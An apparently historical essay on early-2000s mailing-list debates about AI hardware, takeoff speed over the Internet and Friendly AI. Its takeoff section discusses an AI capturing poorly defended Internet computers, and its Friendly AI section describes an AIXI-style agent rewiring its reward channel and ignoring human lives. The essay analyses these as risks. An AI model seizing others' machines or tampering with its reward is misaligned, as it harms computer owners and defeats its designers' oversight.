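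On 6 May 2001 Jim Fehlinger complained on the Extropians mailing list that computer hardware was still "too static" for AI. He wanted something like nerve tissue, which keeps changing its own connections as it works. He thought evolved FPGAs might be useful in the meantime. An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip that engineers can rewire after it leaves the factory. To evolve one, a program tries many circuit designs, keeps the best and varies them again.

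Rogers called plasticity "utterly irrelevant". He argued that only the way the data interacted mattered, and that software on an ordinary processor could reproduce any interaction that changing circuits could. He asked for one thing that evolvable hardware could do and software could not. Fehlinger responded by asking him to name one of the planet's trillions of living brains that anyone had replicated in software. Rogers answered that it made no difference that nobody had done it yet, as long as it was possible, and that people had also taken a while to learn powered flight.

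Rogers was right that a chip with fixed wiring can, in principle, simulate a circuit whose connections change. The chip can run a program that lists every connection, along with the rules by which the connections change, and applies those rules repeatedly. His argument would fail only if nerve tissue did something that no program can reproduce. Rogers called this "invoking magic", which is a little unfair, since the physicist Roger Penrose had defended a version of the idea at length. But plasticity alone gives no reason to believe it.

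Eugene Leitl, another list member, gave an obvious answer to the challenge, that evolvable hardware is faster. Rogers asked "fast at what?" and said that FPGAs offered few advantages per transistor outside niche markets. Fehlinger made the related point that software is no use without "big enough iron to run it on", and asked what would count as reasonable hardware.

Rogers gave no figure. He said the question was not relevant to whether something is AI, then argued that conventional and evolvable chips would perform about equally well anyway. He reasoned that any algorithm has an optimal form for any architecture, and that a given number of transistors can do only so much computing, however a designer arranges them. He concluded that a conventional chip should come within a factor of ten of an evolvable one.

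That doesn't follow, because a machine's best program for a task may still be very slow. If a chip has a billion elements that each update a million times per second, a processor that handles a billion updates per second, one after another, needs about 12 days to reproduce one second of the chip's activity. The two machines could have the same number of transistors, because most transistors in an ordinary computer are memory and are idle at any given moment. Rogers half acknowledged this when he asked for a processor that could "properly utilize" as many transistors as the brain has neurons.

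He ended the argument with "yada yada Kolmogorov". If he meant that changing computers barely alters the length of the shortest program, that doesn't limit how long the program takes to run.

Later that month, Robert Bradbury estimated on the list that a human brain performs at least 10^16 operations per second and a typical networked computer about 10^9. At those rates, one computer would need nearly four months to do one second of the brain's work, and about 190 years to hold a ten-minute conversation. Rogers could still call this AI, but Fehlinger could fairly reply that it would be too slow for anyone to finish a conversation with it.

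Each man has since proved partly right. Today's strongest AI systems run on silicon, which Fehlinger had ruled out, but developers train them on thousands of chips, so he was right that large computers would be needed. Training a model with 10^26 operations would take Bradbury's computer about three billion years, and even a thousandth as many operations would take it three million.

### How fast could an AI take off?

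Three weeks after the exchange with Fehlinger, list member Spike Jones asked what would happen if someone created a seed AI that year. He suspected the world had too little computing power for anything but a slow Singularity. Yudkowsky replied that the Internet already had enough, and much of it was "poorly defended", so an AI could presumably take it over.

Rogers (2001), in *AI over the Internet*, sided with Jones. He wrote that existing infrastructure was "totally inadequate" for a fast takeoff through the Internet and would probably remain so for quite some time. He thought a usable AI in someone's basement was "perfectly feasible", and that it could grow step by step as its owner added computers nearby. He considered this far more realistic than an AI that took over the Internet, "at least for the next several years".

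This judgement about hardware is the nearest thing to a timeline in his known posts. Someone could think a basement AI feasible on the computers of 2001 and still expect the software to take decades. Rogers went further in his SL4 announcement of September 2003, saying that the hard part was mostly done, though "a lot of work" remained. He did not say that he expected AGI within years, though a reader might infer it.

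Bradbury doubted that the Internet was so poorly defended. He calculated that an AI would have to capture about one in 1,000 machines to match one brain, and most machines were behind firewalls. He assumed ten billion machines, more than the number of people then alive. With half a billion, the AI would need one in 50. Rogers thought there were enough unprotected computers for an AI to ignore the others, but that capturing the unprotected ones would do it little good.

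His reason was that adding computers eventually makes a distributed system slower. Suppose a job takes one computer 10,000 seconds. If n computers share the work equally, and each computer in the group adds c seconds of communication, then:

time in seconds = 10,000/n + c × n

On a slow network, c might be 1. A hundred computers then finish in 200 seconds, but 1,000 take 1,010 seconds, and 10,000 are no faster than one. On a fast local network where c is 0.01, the job finishes fastest with 1,000 computers, in 20 seconds. Rogers expected an AI on the Internet to reach its peak "very early indeed". He added that a seed AI would know enough to work this out, and so would probably not spread.

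Yudkowsky did not think the network would be much of an obstacle for a mind made of software. If people had evolved to write code, he wrote, they might think it impossible to make sense of trillions of incoming photons, which human eyes and brains do all the time. Rogers replied that he was talking about limits, not difficulty. Anyone could prove these limits with pencil and paper, he said, and greater intelligence would not remove them.

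Yudkowsky accepted that the Internet was hopelessly slow for a mind organized like a human brain, where a signal can reach any other part in roughly one tick of the brain's clock. But he argued that an AI could send out many independent pieces of work and collect the results a minute or an hour later. It could have very large, slow thoughts or a huge number of small, fast ones. Nobody, he said, could calculate from the delays alone how much worse it would think.

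Rogers allowed that an AI could grow "*VERY* slowly" over the Internet, but thought a well-designed basement cluster would overtake it, probably without anyone noticing. A task that took the cluster a day might take the distributed AI years, and a seed AI might never reach critical mass. This estimate seems to conflict with his earlier claim to Fehlinger that an algorithm could run about equally well on very different hardware. The two claims are compatible only if the earlier one is limited to machines whose parts can communicate about equally quickly, a condition Rogers did not state.

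Another list member thought nobody knew who was right. Few known problems suited the Internet, as Rogers said, but some design for a mind might. The same writer also pointed out a problem for Yudkowsky. If an AI needs the Internet's resources to become superhuman, but must be superhuman to redesign itself for the Internet, it can never do either. An AI that was brilliant at software design and mediocre at everything else might avoid this problem.

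On what seems the fairest reading of the dispute, Rogers could not rule out every possible design, because his limits apply to a given algorithm with a given need for communication. But Yudkowsky had said that the existing Internet was enough, so he needed some reason to think that a suitable design existed.

None of this shows what Rogers thought about a hard takeoff on better hardware. In a related thread, Yudkowsky described a fast path, where an AI passes some threshold and soon becomes superintelligent, and a slow one, where it stays near human level for fifty years. Rogers's theory could support either. If an induction engine is already close to the theoretical limit, it has little to gain from rewriting its own code and has to wait for more memory. But if memory is all it lacks, an owner with enough money could buy more and make it far more capable in an afternoon. Rogers is not known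 to have drawn either inference from his theory.

### Could it be made Friendly?

Rogers does not say in any known post whether he thought Friendly AI was possible. He posted in a September 2000 Extropians thread called "Why would AI want to be friendly?", but he argued there about competition.

Brent Allsop had suggested that intelligent beings stop competing and start to share, because anyone's progress is good for everyone. Rogers disagreed, writing that competition among intelligent, self-directed entities stays fierce but mostly moves out of the "grossly physical domain". A being that can forecast the losses and gains from its actions will usually find something less wasteful than brute force. It will also recognize a losing position early and give it up with as little loss as possible, much as a good chess player resigns.

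This is reasonable for rivals of similar strength, who would both lose heavily in a fight. It is less reassuring when one side is much stronger, since that side may lose least by using force. Leitl wrote that civilization was still expanding into empty territory, and that physical competition might "come back with a vengeance" as the expansion ended. He also pointed out that everyone's plans change the situation that everyone else is planning for. Rogers answered that planners expect such changes, as chess players do. But chess has only two players and fixed rules. With thousands of players, forecasts get worse, which weakens Rogers's reason for expecting subtle methods.

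Yudkowsky's worry in the same thread did not depend on competition. One member had imagined that an AI would resent wasting its time on people's "puny, little problems". Yudkowsky answered that humans would feel this way because they had evolved to. When someone else asked why an AI would bother exterminating billions of people, Yudkowsky said it would have no motive to. The danger he saw was that it would see no particular difference between humans and other matter, and would use humans for spare parts. Rogers's forecasting argument does not address this danger, because people who pose no threat to an AI are not rivals it needs to outmanoeuvre.

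Rogers's assertion on SL4 that a successful AI project could not be controlled also does not show whether he thought AI could be made Friendly. A Friendly AI is supposed to be safe even if nobody can control it, so someone who agreed with Rogers might give up on safe AI or might decide that Friendliness was the only hope.

The following January, Yudkowsky (2005) wrote in *Technical definitions of FAI* that being sure of success would require an accurate model of the AI that puts "essentially *all*" of its probability on Friendly outcomes. The designers would write this model down explicitly and have the AI check its own code against it. They would also allow for faulty chips, so that one flipped bit could not ruin the system.

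The standard is so strict because small risks add up. If an AI has a 99.9% chance of keeping its goals each time it rewrites itself, it has about a 37% chance of still having them after 1,000 rewrites. Yudkowsky therefore wanted a proof that an AI's goals were an invariant, a property that survives every change. In chess, the colour of a bishop's square is an invariant. We can prove this without examining every possible game, because a diagonal move never changes the colour.

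He divided the work into four problems:

1. Specify a class of invariants that one can prove a self-improving AI will obey.
2. Design an AI that proves it obeys a given invariant.
3. Find a reliable way to translate a human intention into an invariant.
4. Intend something good.

The first two face a well-known obstacle. By Rice's theorem, no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will behave in a given way. This does not rule out Yudkowsky's plan, because he needed a proof for only one program, and its designers could design it to make the proof easier. But the AI would have to reject any improvement it could not prove safe, including some safe and useful ones that a less careful rival could adopt.

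Yudkowsky used AIXI, the model Rogers admired, to show why the third problem matters. He imagined a self-improving version that provably always maximized its "reward channel". Its designers might picture the channel as a big green button they press when pleased. The AI could redirect the channel to an internal counter and increase the number itself. The theorem would still hold, but the designers would have "proved something unhelpful". Even if the channel stayed attached to the button, the AI would do whatever kept the reward at its maximum, without regard for human lives.

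Rogers's theory of intelligence leaves open whether AGI can be made Friendly. Solomonoff induction makes the same predictions whatever an agent wants, and AIXI's designers have to supply the reward.

His view of how an AI would be built suggests a difficulty for Yudkowsky's plan, although this too is an inference. Rogers expected a small core program and an enormous, tightly connected body of learned structure, and he told Fehlinger that the complexity of the data was what mattered. If he was right, an AI that checked only its code would miss most of what determined its behaviour. A proof could still cover the rest if it held for any data the AI might learn, as the proof about the bishop holds for any sequence of moves. But "good for humanity" is harder to define than "white square", because it would have to be defined in terms of whatever concepts the AI had formed for itself.
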